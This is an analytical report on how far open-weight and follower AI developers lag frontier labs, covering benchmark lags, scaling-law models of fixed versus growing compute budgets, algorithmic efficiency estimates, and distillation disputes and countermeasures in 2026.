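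The best open model is also too large for many people to run themselves. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup uses at least 64 AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A small company that runs models on its own machines may therefore be several months further behind than the headline figures show.

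### Developers improve most where they trail

Followers may be closing particular gaps even if the overall lag stays the same. Raman, Fang and Chen studied this in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), using data from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They used eight categories of question, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

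For each new release, Raman and colleagues compared a developer's improvement in a category with its previous gap to the best rival. They allowed for the developer's usual progress in that category and for changes that affected all developers in the same quarter. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study, and it persisted after the researchers checked whether low scores had bounced back by chance.

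This is good evidence that developers work on their weak spots, or find them easier to improve, but weaker evidence that followers catch up overall. A developer that is worse at coding than at mathematics can improve its coding to match and still not catch up, because leaders may be improving at both.

The same data do show the field getting more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of different developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, which suggests that the crowding isn't just one company releasing many similar models.

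The field near the top can become more crowded even as the best open model falls slightly further behind, because many of the models there are closed. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) reports Mozilla's figures from the same website. The lead of closed models over open ones fell from 8.04% in January 2024 to 0.5% that August and briefly disappeared after R1 came out. By March 2026 it was back up to 3.3%. Votes may also fail to reflect differences on hard problems, since most visitors cannot easily tell which of two good answers is correct.

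Raman and colleagues also built a mathematical model of this competition, in which all gaps eventually vanish if further investment brings ever smaller gains and developers keep closing a large enough share of their distance to the leader. Followers could catch up this way, but one that cannot afford to keep improving would not meet these conditions.

### Whether the lag has shrunk

The best open models were probably further behind in 2023 than they are now. Since January 2025 their lag on public tests has mostly stayed between two and six months, with no clear trend. On private tests it has probably grown. This record fits a fixed lag better than steady catch-up or a compounding lead, but it covers only a few years.

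The trend in the lag depends heavily on the starting point. On yaroslavvb's measure, the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, and was down to 3.4 months by June 2026. But R1 came out only 25 days after V3 and was 4.3 months behind on Raschka's index, so starting from R1 removes most of the fall.

Raschka's figures also rise and fall. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind that November.

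RedMonk instead asked when open models became good enough for serious work. Using the closed models of November 2025 as one possible standard, it judged that open models reached that level in April 2026, or July at the latest. That lag of five to eight months is a little longer than most of the general indexes show.

A follower can nearly catch up with one strong release and then fall behind again. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported that Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points before Moonshot published its weights. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. By late November, Kimi was at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 was at 65. Artificial Analysis had probably changed its tests, since Kimi's own score fell, but Anthropic had also released a better model.

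Doubleword's *Prediction* forecast in its title that a frontier open model would appear on 3 December 2026. On that day, the best open model on Raschka's index was still Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points to Fable 5.2's 368. Doubleword had also calculated open models' lag on each of 18 Artificial Analysis measures. The average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures had grown moderately.

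Lambert expects open models to stay close in coding because GitHub holds so much public code and computers can check automatically whether a program works. Coding is a large part of AI research, so followers may be closer to automating that part than their average lag across all skills implies. Choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results are much harder to check automatically, so a short lag in coding is weak evidence of how far behind followers are at those tasks.

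## Whether more computing power keeps buying a lead

The record since 2022 is too short to show how ten or twenty years of unequal budgets would affect a lead. Leaders can afford far more computing power than followers, but each extra unit may improve a model less than the one before. Better chips and methods also lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance for everyone. Followers could come close to the leaders' performance without matching their spending. Whether they do depends on how people measure performance and whether they need the best model or one that is good enough.

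### Cheaper training helps both sides

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of such savings. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer gets better performance for the same money.

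They imagine a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first none of them can afford to train a model with some new capability. As training gets cheaper, the large developer can afford it first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual can train such a model, the large developer's models can do much more.

Small developers can catch up when performance nears a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a large budget now adds almost no accuracy. Where performance is still far below its ceiling, leaders can widen their lead by raising their budgets and keeping new methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that AI companies' investments rose about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. Their model doesn't quantify how quickly returns diminish, so we can't use it to determine whether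 diminishing returns outweigh the leaders' larger budgets and secrecy.

### The meek models argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, supply the numbers. A meek model is one that a developer trains on a small, fixed budget. They compare a developer that spends $1,000 on every model with a frontier developer that also starts at $1,000 but spends more each year. Their measure is loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better:

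*L* = 1.7 + 1070 / *C*^0.155

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is effective compute, counted in arithmetic operations. The 1.7 is loss that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two constants come from earlier experiments. The exponent is only 0.155, so returns diminish steeply. A developer needs nearly 90 times as much effective compute to halve the removable part of the loss.

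Gundlach and colleagues assume three yearly growth rates:

- Hardware performs 1.4 times as many operations per dollar.
- Better methods make each operation worth 2.8 times as much.
- The frontier developer spends 3.57 times as much money.

The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the frontier's grows 14-fold. At the start, $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ operations, which leaves 0.85 of removable loss. After *t* years,

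gap in loss = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*))

| Years | Frontier's spending per model | Fixed-budget loss | Frontier loss | Gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.550 | 2.550 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 2.388 | 2.265 | 0.123 | 6 months |
| 3 | $46,000 | 2.150 | 1.949 | 0.201 | 17 months |
| 5 | $581,000 | 1.995 | 1.810 | 0.185 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $338 million | 1.802 | 1.714 | 0.088 | 4.8 years |
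| 20 | $114 trillion | 1.712 | 1.700 | 0.012 | 9.6 years |

The gap peaks at 0.20 after about 3.3 years (ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57)). It then shrinks because the frontier developer has less and less loss left to remove. After five years, the frontier developer can lower its loss by at most another 0.11, while the fixed-budget developer can still lower its loss by 0.29.

The last column shows that the fixed-budget developer never reduces its lag behind the frontier. In year 10 it reaches a loss that the frontier reached after 5.2 years, and its lag keeps growing by nearly six months a year. The gap in loss narrows only because each month of lag corresponds to a smaller and smaller difference in loss.

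Most followers in this debate do raise their budgets. If a follower always had a tenth of the leader's effective compute, it would stay about 10 months behind under these growth rates. The gap between their losses would always be 43% of the leader's remaining removable loss, so the gap would shrink from the first year as the leader improves. The follower's performance can therefore converge with the leader's even while its lag in months stays the same.

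The example can't run for its full twenty years, because the frontier developer would end up spending about as much on one model as the whole world produces in a year. This weakens the argument only a little. If the leader stopped raising its budget, the gap in loss would close sooner, and Gundlach and colleagues found that a halt after five years made little difference. The timing of the peak is less certain, since an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, puts it after roughly ten years.

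It is also hard to know how much a small gap in loss matters. By another of their formulas, when the gap peaks, an ideal observer who accepts a 5% risk of error would need about 13 tokens (words or parts of words) to tell which model predicts better. In year 20, the observer would need about 220 tokens, which is still only a long paragraph.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens quickly approached the best models at any price on MMLU-Pro. But when they compared models of a fixed size, a rough proxy for a fixed training budget, the gap to the best models seemed constant or growing. Cheap models may do well because their developers distilled them from expensive ones, so the first result is better evidence of what customers can access than of what a small developer can build alone.

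A more serious problem is that the formula describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results. A model trained this way can learn skills that were not in its original text, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their conclusion holds for such models.

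### Measures with and without a ceiling

Loss favours followers partly because it cannot fall below 1.7. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a sequel that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson co-wrote, ask what happens with other measures. They take any smooth measure of performance, *P*, that never falls as effective compute rises. They then compare two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates, and prove two results:

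- If *P* has an upper bound, the gap between the developers eventually shrinks to zero.
- If *P* has no upper bound, the gap shrinks to zero only if *P* grows more slowly than log log *C*, meaning that *P* / log log *C* tends to zero. The proof requires that *P* does not speed up and slow down erratically.

The first result holds because both developers approach the same ceiling. The second follows from the growth rates above. The natural logarithm of *C* rises by 2.64 a year for the frontier developer and 1.37 for the fixed-budget one, so on a measure that follows log *C* the gap grows by 1.27 every year. On a measure that follows log log *C*, the gap settles at a constant ln(2.64 / 1.37), or 0.66, because taking the logarithm again turns the ratio of the two rates into a difference.

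Very few useful measures grow more slowly than ln ln *C*, which rises only from 3.8 to 4.5 when *C* rises from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations. In practice, an unbounded measure will nearly always favour the developer whose compute grows faster.

If a follower keeps a constant tenth of the leader's compute, its gap stays the same on a measure that follows log *C* and vanishes on any measure that grows more slowly. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that overall capability, inferred from many benchmarks, rises roughly in line with log *C*. If so, such a follower would stay a fixed number of points behind, while one on a fixed budget would fall further behind every year.

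The same skill can be measured on a scale that has an upper limit or on one that doesn't. If a model has a small chance *ε* of failing at each step, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.69 / *ε* steps. That is 69 steps for a model that fails at 1% of them, and 693 for one that fails at 0.1%. The success rate per step cannot exceed 100%, so followers close the gap on that measure. Task length has no such limit, and it doubles each time the failure rate halves. Engineers also count reliability in nines, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine takes about the same multiple of compute, so a leader whose compute grows faster than its followers' keeps extending its lead in nines.

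Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizons. Their fixed-budget developer is level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and never raises its spending, so it moves along the frontier's path at 55% of the speed. They assume that the frontier's time horizon doubles every seven months. Their formulas give these values for the start of each year:

| Year | Frontier's time horizon | Fixed-budget time horizon | Frontier's success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks |
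|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50 minutes | 19 minutes | 46% | 27% |
| 2027 | 9 hours | 1.2 hours | 87% | 53% |
| 2030 | 318 hours | 8 hours | 99% | 86% |
| 2035 | 121,000 hours | 217 hours | 100% | 99% |

A customer with one-hour tasks would see the largest gap, 34 percentage points, around the end of 2026 and almost none by 2035. For four-hour tasks, the gap peaks about a year later, at 47 percentage points. A customer who wanted to hand over a year-long project would need the frontier model throughout.

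Fogelson and colleagues describe these figures as stylised rather than as forecasts. If GPT-4 cost $60 million to $100 million, the leader in the 2035 row would have to spend tens of trillions of dollars on a single model. Real followers have done much better than the fixed-budget developer, which would be 20 months behind at the start of 2027. The best open-weight models have stayed within a few months of the frontier on most public tests because their developers have raised budgets and copied the leaders.

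The assumed doubling time is also hard to reconcile with the loss formula. Under that formula, halving the removable loss takes about 20 months at the frontier's growth rate. If failures per step fell in proportion, time horizons would also double about every 20 months, roughly three times the doubling time METR measured. Something besides the steady fall in loss, most likely reinforcement learning, must account for much of the recent progress on long tasks. How quickly the returns to reinforcement learning diminish is an open question.

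How much a model gains from using more compute while answering also varies by task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested six models with increasing amounts of it. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, all six stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On hacking challenges and TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks, even the largest budgets seemed too small to show where improvement stops. A richer developer could therefore buy better results on hacking and command-line tasks, but not on HealthBench.

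### How fast an old capability gets cheaper

The faster methods improve, the sooner followers catch up with leaders on a bounded measure. Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 2.8-fold a year is at the low end of current estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The last column below shows how long it would take, at each rate, for the training compute needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of 100.

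| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | What it covers | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | First stage of training, 2012 to 2023 | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | Mostly the first stage, without distilled models | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | All stages of training | 2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years |
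| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 1.1 years |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The threefold figure leaves out later stages of training, which produced reasoning models, and most of the recent period, when developers put enormous effort into better training data. Epoch AI thinks better data probably accounts for most of the progress that people usually attribute to better algorithms.

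Distillation also has a large effect. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the original, which is reasonable for a follower that can use somebody else's model but misleading as an estimate of the compute needed to reach a new capability. MIRI includes distilled models, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves them out of its main method.

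The highest figure also depends on how one averages noisy data. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI tracked how the least compute used to reach that score fell over time and fitted a line. The yearly efficiency gains ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted toward the better-documented scores was about 60-fold. Excluding two heavily trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, lowered the average to 44-fold but did not change the median, so the median is the safer number.

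Higher running costs offset some of the savings in training. In April 2025 Alibaba released a small Qwen3 model that outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model released seven months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and MIRI found that the many extra tokens made it cost more to run. Later models may also do better simply because developers have tuned them to well-known tests. Both problems inflate estimates of how fast capabilities get cheaper.

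A rate of tenfold a year would help the fixed-budget developer considerably. In the earlier example, the gap would peak after two years instead of 3.3, and at 0.12 instead of 0.20. But some methods save less compute in small training runs than in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two such changes: the switch to the Transformer design, which nearly all language models now use, and a better balance between model size and training data.

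Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that for a very small training run of 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency has doubled about every 13 months instead of every eight. If the fixed-budget developer improved at that slower rate, the gap would peak at 0.30 after nearly four years and then shrink. Moonshot, whose training runs are millions of times larger, would lose much less.

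### When a long timeline helps followers

More time helps followers catch up in uses that need only a good enough model, such as sorting invoices. In chess, any budget phone can now run a program that beats the world champion. Even if the compute needed to train a given capability fell only threefold a year, it would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. A model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost under $2,000, before any fall in chip prices. Nobody knows whether the trend can last that long, but a much slower decline would still put today's frontier capabilities within reach of thousands of developers.

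The same applies to capabilities that become dangerous once a model is good enough, such as guiding a novice through the key steps in making a weapon. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that continued progress could let people train catastrophically dangerous models on small clusters that no government monitors. For such capabilities, Fogelson and colleagues expect chip export controls to delay a rival but not stop it permanently.

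If advanced AI arrives in 2045 instead of 2028, followers will start from a stronger position, but their lag behind the leaders may be no shorter. Under Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates, a developer on a fixed budget takes 1.9 times as long as the leaders to reach any given level of capability. It would need nearly eight years if the leaders needed four, and 29 if they needed 15. To keep the lag short, a follower would have to raise its budget along with the leaders or learn from them.

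Extra years help followers least in contests where the prize goes to whoever is ahead. A chess program's chance of beating a human approaches 100% as it improves, but its chance of beating the best rival program depends on the difference in strength between them. If the leader improves faster, the follower wins less often even as it improves. Pilz and colleagues give share trading and lawsuits as examples, since a slightly faster trader or the side with a slightly better argument can take the whole gain. Competition to develop the next generation of AI could work the same way if the first developer to succeed wins most of the customers and investment.

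The mix of these two kinds of use also affects how long leaders can keep outspending everyone else. Fogelson and colleagues point out that budgets can grow exponentially only while revenue grows fast enough to justify them. If customers mostly want models that are good enough, leaders will eventually struggle to charge more for better ones, and their lead in computing power could begin to shrink. A long timeline gives that more time to happen before advanced AI arrives. If the largest profits instead come from contests that only the best model can win, leaders will have reason to keep raising their budgets for as long as investors will fund them.

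## How followers copy leaders and whether leaders can prevent it

Developers with smaller budgets than the leaders can still learn from them by reading their research, hiring their staff, or rebuilding a method once they know it works. They can also train their own models on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. Leaders can keep their methods secret, but customers who buy access to a model will still see its answers.

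### Research papers, staff and rebuilt methods

When a leader publishes a research paper describing a method, every follower can start using the method that day. How long followers wait depends on when the leader publishes, if it publishes at all. Leaders also read what followers publish, so DeepSeek's techniques for saving computing power can help OpenAI too.

Staff who change employers bring unpublished know-how, such as which experiments failed. They can share it in their first week, although each person knows only part of how a company builds its models. Epoch AI notes that researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, but others have moved the other way, from universities to the large companies.

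Rebuilding a method takes longer, because the follower starts with little more than the knowledge that it works. In late 2020 Google's DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew the outline of its design, but not the exact architecture or training methods, built RoseTTAFold within about seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a 100-point measure of accuracy, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2. By Epoch AI's estimates, it took about half as much computing power to train. But DeepMind published its full method the same day the academics published theirs, so anyone who had waited would have got the more accurate system.

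Reasoning models spread faster. DeepSeek released R1 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's method, whose central step was reinforcement learning on problems with answers a computer can check. An early version of the model learned this way alone, with no examples of good reasoning to imitate. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

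DeepSeek may still have copied OpenAI's models unintentionally, because the web pages in its training data included many answers those models had written. To check whether the method worked without text from reasoning models, Guo and colleagues applied it to a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version.

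Epoch AI reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If this is true, discovering the method was a small part of the delay before Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025.

### Why a delay remains once the method is known

Even if a follower learns everything about a leader's new model on the day it is released, the follower still has to train its own. If training takes three months, the follower's version comes out three months after the leader's, and the leader has spent those months working on its next model.

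The research institute AI2 has published an unusually full timetable for such a training run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips and cost roughly $2.75 million. Pre-training and related stages took 47 days, and post-training, which teaches the model to reason and follow instructions, took nine. These figures leave out most of the research, because the team had already developed its training recipe on smaller models. A further 21 days of reinforcement learning produced an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think.

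Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the leader when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026. A three-month training run that began after the leader's release could not have finished in that time. A follower can respond this quickly if it already has a strong base model and repeats only the post-training, or if it was already working on similar ideas. Abilities that depend on a larger base model probably take longer to copy.

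Followers also have to do their own research. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that copying has not spared them most of that work.

### What distillation transfers

Distillation lets a follower copy what a model can do without knowing how its developer built it. The follower collects questions, has the stronger model (the teacher) answer them, discards poor answers, and trains its own model (the student) on the rest. In the original technique, the student learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. A company that uses a rival's model over the internet usually sees only the finished text, which carries less information but can still be enough for distillation.

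Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese developers because they can pay for a difficult answer once and use it repeatedly.

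To measure how much a student model can learn, Guo and colleagues trained smaller models on 800,000 examples produced by R1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, on easier competition mathematics (MATH-500), on postgraduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) and on programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | How it learned to reason | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
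|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Mainly reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Distillation from R1 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Distillation from R1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Distillation from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
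| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Its own reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | Not a reasoning model | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The largest student kept 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA. It also did much better than the same base model trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. The student's training examples came to about 4 billion tokens, while DeepSeek pre-trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion, about 3,700 times as many.

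Smaller students learned less, and their skills were uneven. The smallest scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but did worse on science and programming. Its 33.8% on GPQA suggests little knowledge of science, since guessing would score 25%.

### How much computing power distillation saves

The compute that distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI calculates that distilling R1 cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score severalfold, and for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude. The MATH figure is a poor guide to general ability because the test covers one narrow skill. Most of the models also score above 90% on it, so a small improvement in score can look like an enormous saving in compute.

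Olmo 3 provides evidence from a wider range of tests. AI2 trained it using distillation among other methods. AI2 used about a sixth as many training tokens as Alibaba did for Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size, so training took roughly a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size on several tests, but Ettinger and colleagues claim only to have narrowed the gap with those models. In their results, Olmo 3.1 Think beats Qwen 3 32B on 7 of 16 tests. It is far better at following precise instructions and about 10 points worse on GPQA. Better data also contributed to the reduction in compute, so distillation alone probably reduced it by less than a factor of six.

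OpenAI's smaller models also suggest a severalfold saving. Judging by their speed, its mini models may have several times fewer parameters than the models it distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse than the larger ones on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a threefold compute saving available only to the follower would cut the lag from about 10 months to about five, close to the four months measured in early 2026. A twofold saving would cut it by about three months and a fivefold saving by about seven. Blocking distillation completely might therefore lengthen the lag by three to seven months, though only gradually, since followers would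 keep the models they already had.

Distillation is also not enough to produce the best reasoning models. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects argues that followers usually need large-scale reinforcement learning to make a model reason well across many kinds of task. The Olmo team found that reinforcement learning improved its model even after the model had learned from examples. Guo and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on their student models but expected it would improve them substantially.

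Reinforcement learning is hard to do on a small budget. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the company succeeded only after moving to larger models. Alibaba's small mathematics model did improve, so a specialised model may not need to be as large.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges each company had with Claude and the skills it sought. The last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Lambert suggested.

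| Company | Exchanges | Skills sought | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | 130 billion |

MiniMax would have collected more than thirty times as much text as Guo and colleagues used to distil R1 into other models. Lambert thought that about 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek would have collected less than half as much text as Guo and colleagues used, so that text probably explains little of its progress. However, using Claude to grade answers could have helped DeepSeek's reinforcement learning more than one would expect from the amount of text.

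Anthropic says it is highly confident that it linked each campaign to the right company. It also claims that these companies' advances depend in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. The exchange counts are weak evidence for that claim, because they measure how much text the companies collected, not how much it improved their models. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

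Distillation can begin soon after a model is released. According to the statement, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In July the US government accused Moonshot of covertly distilling an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). Moonshot said K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was widespread in both China and the US, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

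In September Anthropic accused several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, of distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives Anthropic's new figure as nearly 200 million exchanges, about twelve times the February total. Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation, so the practice may not have grown twelvefold.

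### How leaders try to prevent copying

A developer can most reliably stop a rival from distilling a model by keeping the rival from using it. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos models, and OpenAI allowed only a small group of testers to use the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. The companies were worried mainly about misuse, but such limits also deprive followers of outputs to train on. However, OpenAI's limits protect only Astra's cyber skills, and a company that withholds a whole model gives up revenue it could spend on the next one.

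Leaders can also make a public model less useful for training other models. A student model learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer, so leaders hide much of their models' reasoning. OpenAI says it disrupted an effort to extract this hidden reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic added safeguards in October, including limits on changing conversation history. Anthropic also monitors requests for signs of distillation and shares its findings with other developers, cloud companies and governments.

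These measures can't fully prevent copying, because a customer who pays for Claude to write a program has to receive the program. Followers can also learn from open models such as R1, whose reasoning anyone can read, though these models are usually months behind the frontier.

Security matters because anyone who steals a model's weights gets the model without having to train it, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027*. But even perfect security would not stop employees from changing jobs or rivals from rebuilding a method they know is possible.

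The law has done little to stop distillation so far. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and leading developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would consider sanctions when covert, large-scale distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that month that they were open to acting against such theft, but made no firm commitments. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the United States had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it.

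The US Commerce Department has instead tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to computing power. A rule that took effect on 19 November covers some overseas data centres that rent them large amounts of advanced computing power. Some operators that already do so need permission to continue after 17 February 2027.

### Whether restriction has lengthened the lag

Models released by early November 2026 showed no sign that leaders' restrictions had lengthened followers' lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out nearly nine months after Anthropic described its countermeasures, and it was closer to the frontier at release than Kimi K3 had been in July. In cyber skills, where leaders had restricted access most clearly, the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the lag had fallen.

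Later reports suggest that followers are starting to slow down. Zhipu (Z.ai) missed its expected November date for GLM-5.5. The Business Times attributes the delay partly to safeguards against distillation and reports that Moonshot has slowed too. One person told Reuters that the new chip rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These accounts come from unnamed people, and one late model is not enough to establish a trend.

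Chip restrictions could eventually have a larger effect. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. If the interval doubled to twelve months and each new model still came out as close to the frontier as before, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, which would add about three months to the company's average lag.

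Restrictions on distillation and on remote computing power both tightened in the autumn of 2026, so their effects are hard to separate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the measures against distillation to affect followers sooner, because they disrupt the post-training behind intermediate releases. He expects the limits on computing power to have a major effect on the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. If Chan is right, delays to intermediate releases would suggest that the distillation measures were the cause, while delays to flagship models would suggest that the computing limits were.

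Comparisons of released models also understate the effect of withholding models. If a leader held back each finished model two months longer and a follower still caught up three months after release, the measured lag would not change, but the follower would be two months further behind in what it can build.

### Why copying does not carry followers past leaders

Distillation trains a student to reproduce its teacher's answers, so the student seldom surpasses the teacher across many skills. A follower can go further with its own research and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, slightly more than R1's 79.8%, but it came out about eleven months after R1, and the leaders had advanced further by then. Guo and colleagues conclude that further progress may require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning, which are expensive for followers.

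Copying could still indirectly help a follower overtake the leader. A developer that saves money by copying can spend more on new ideas, and one only a few months behind needs a smaller breakthrough to take the lead. Epoch AI considers this unlikely but does not rule it out.

Followers also depend on leaders to keep releasing new models. Leaders have had a strong reason to do so, because customers' payments help fund the next model. That reason would weaken if a leader could gain more by using a new model for its own research than by selling access to it. Followers could then lose access to the best models to copy just as AI began to speed up AI research.

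## Whether the advantages of open development build up over time

A follower that copies the leaders depends on what they release. Open development could give it other resources, because people publish models, software, data and methods that anyone can build on. If this work accumulates, a follower will have far more to draw on in 2045 than in 2028, but if most of it goes out of date within a year or two, the extra years will add little.

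### What outlasts a model

A base model is a general-purpose model that people adapt for particular uses, often by training it further (fine-tuning). Better base models come out every few months. Some products of open development carry over to the new model, but developers have to redo others.

| Product of open development | What happens when a better base model comes out |
|---|---|
| Model weights | They still run, but most users move to the new model |
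| Fine-tuned variants | Their makers have to repeat the training on the new model |
| Serving software, which runs models on particular hardware | It carries over, with some extra code for the new design |
| Datasets and tests | They carry over until models find them too easy |
| Published methods | They carry over if they still work on larger models |
| Trained people | They keep most of their skills |
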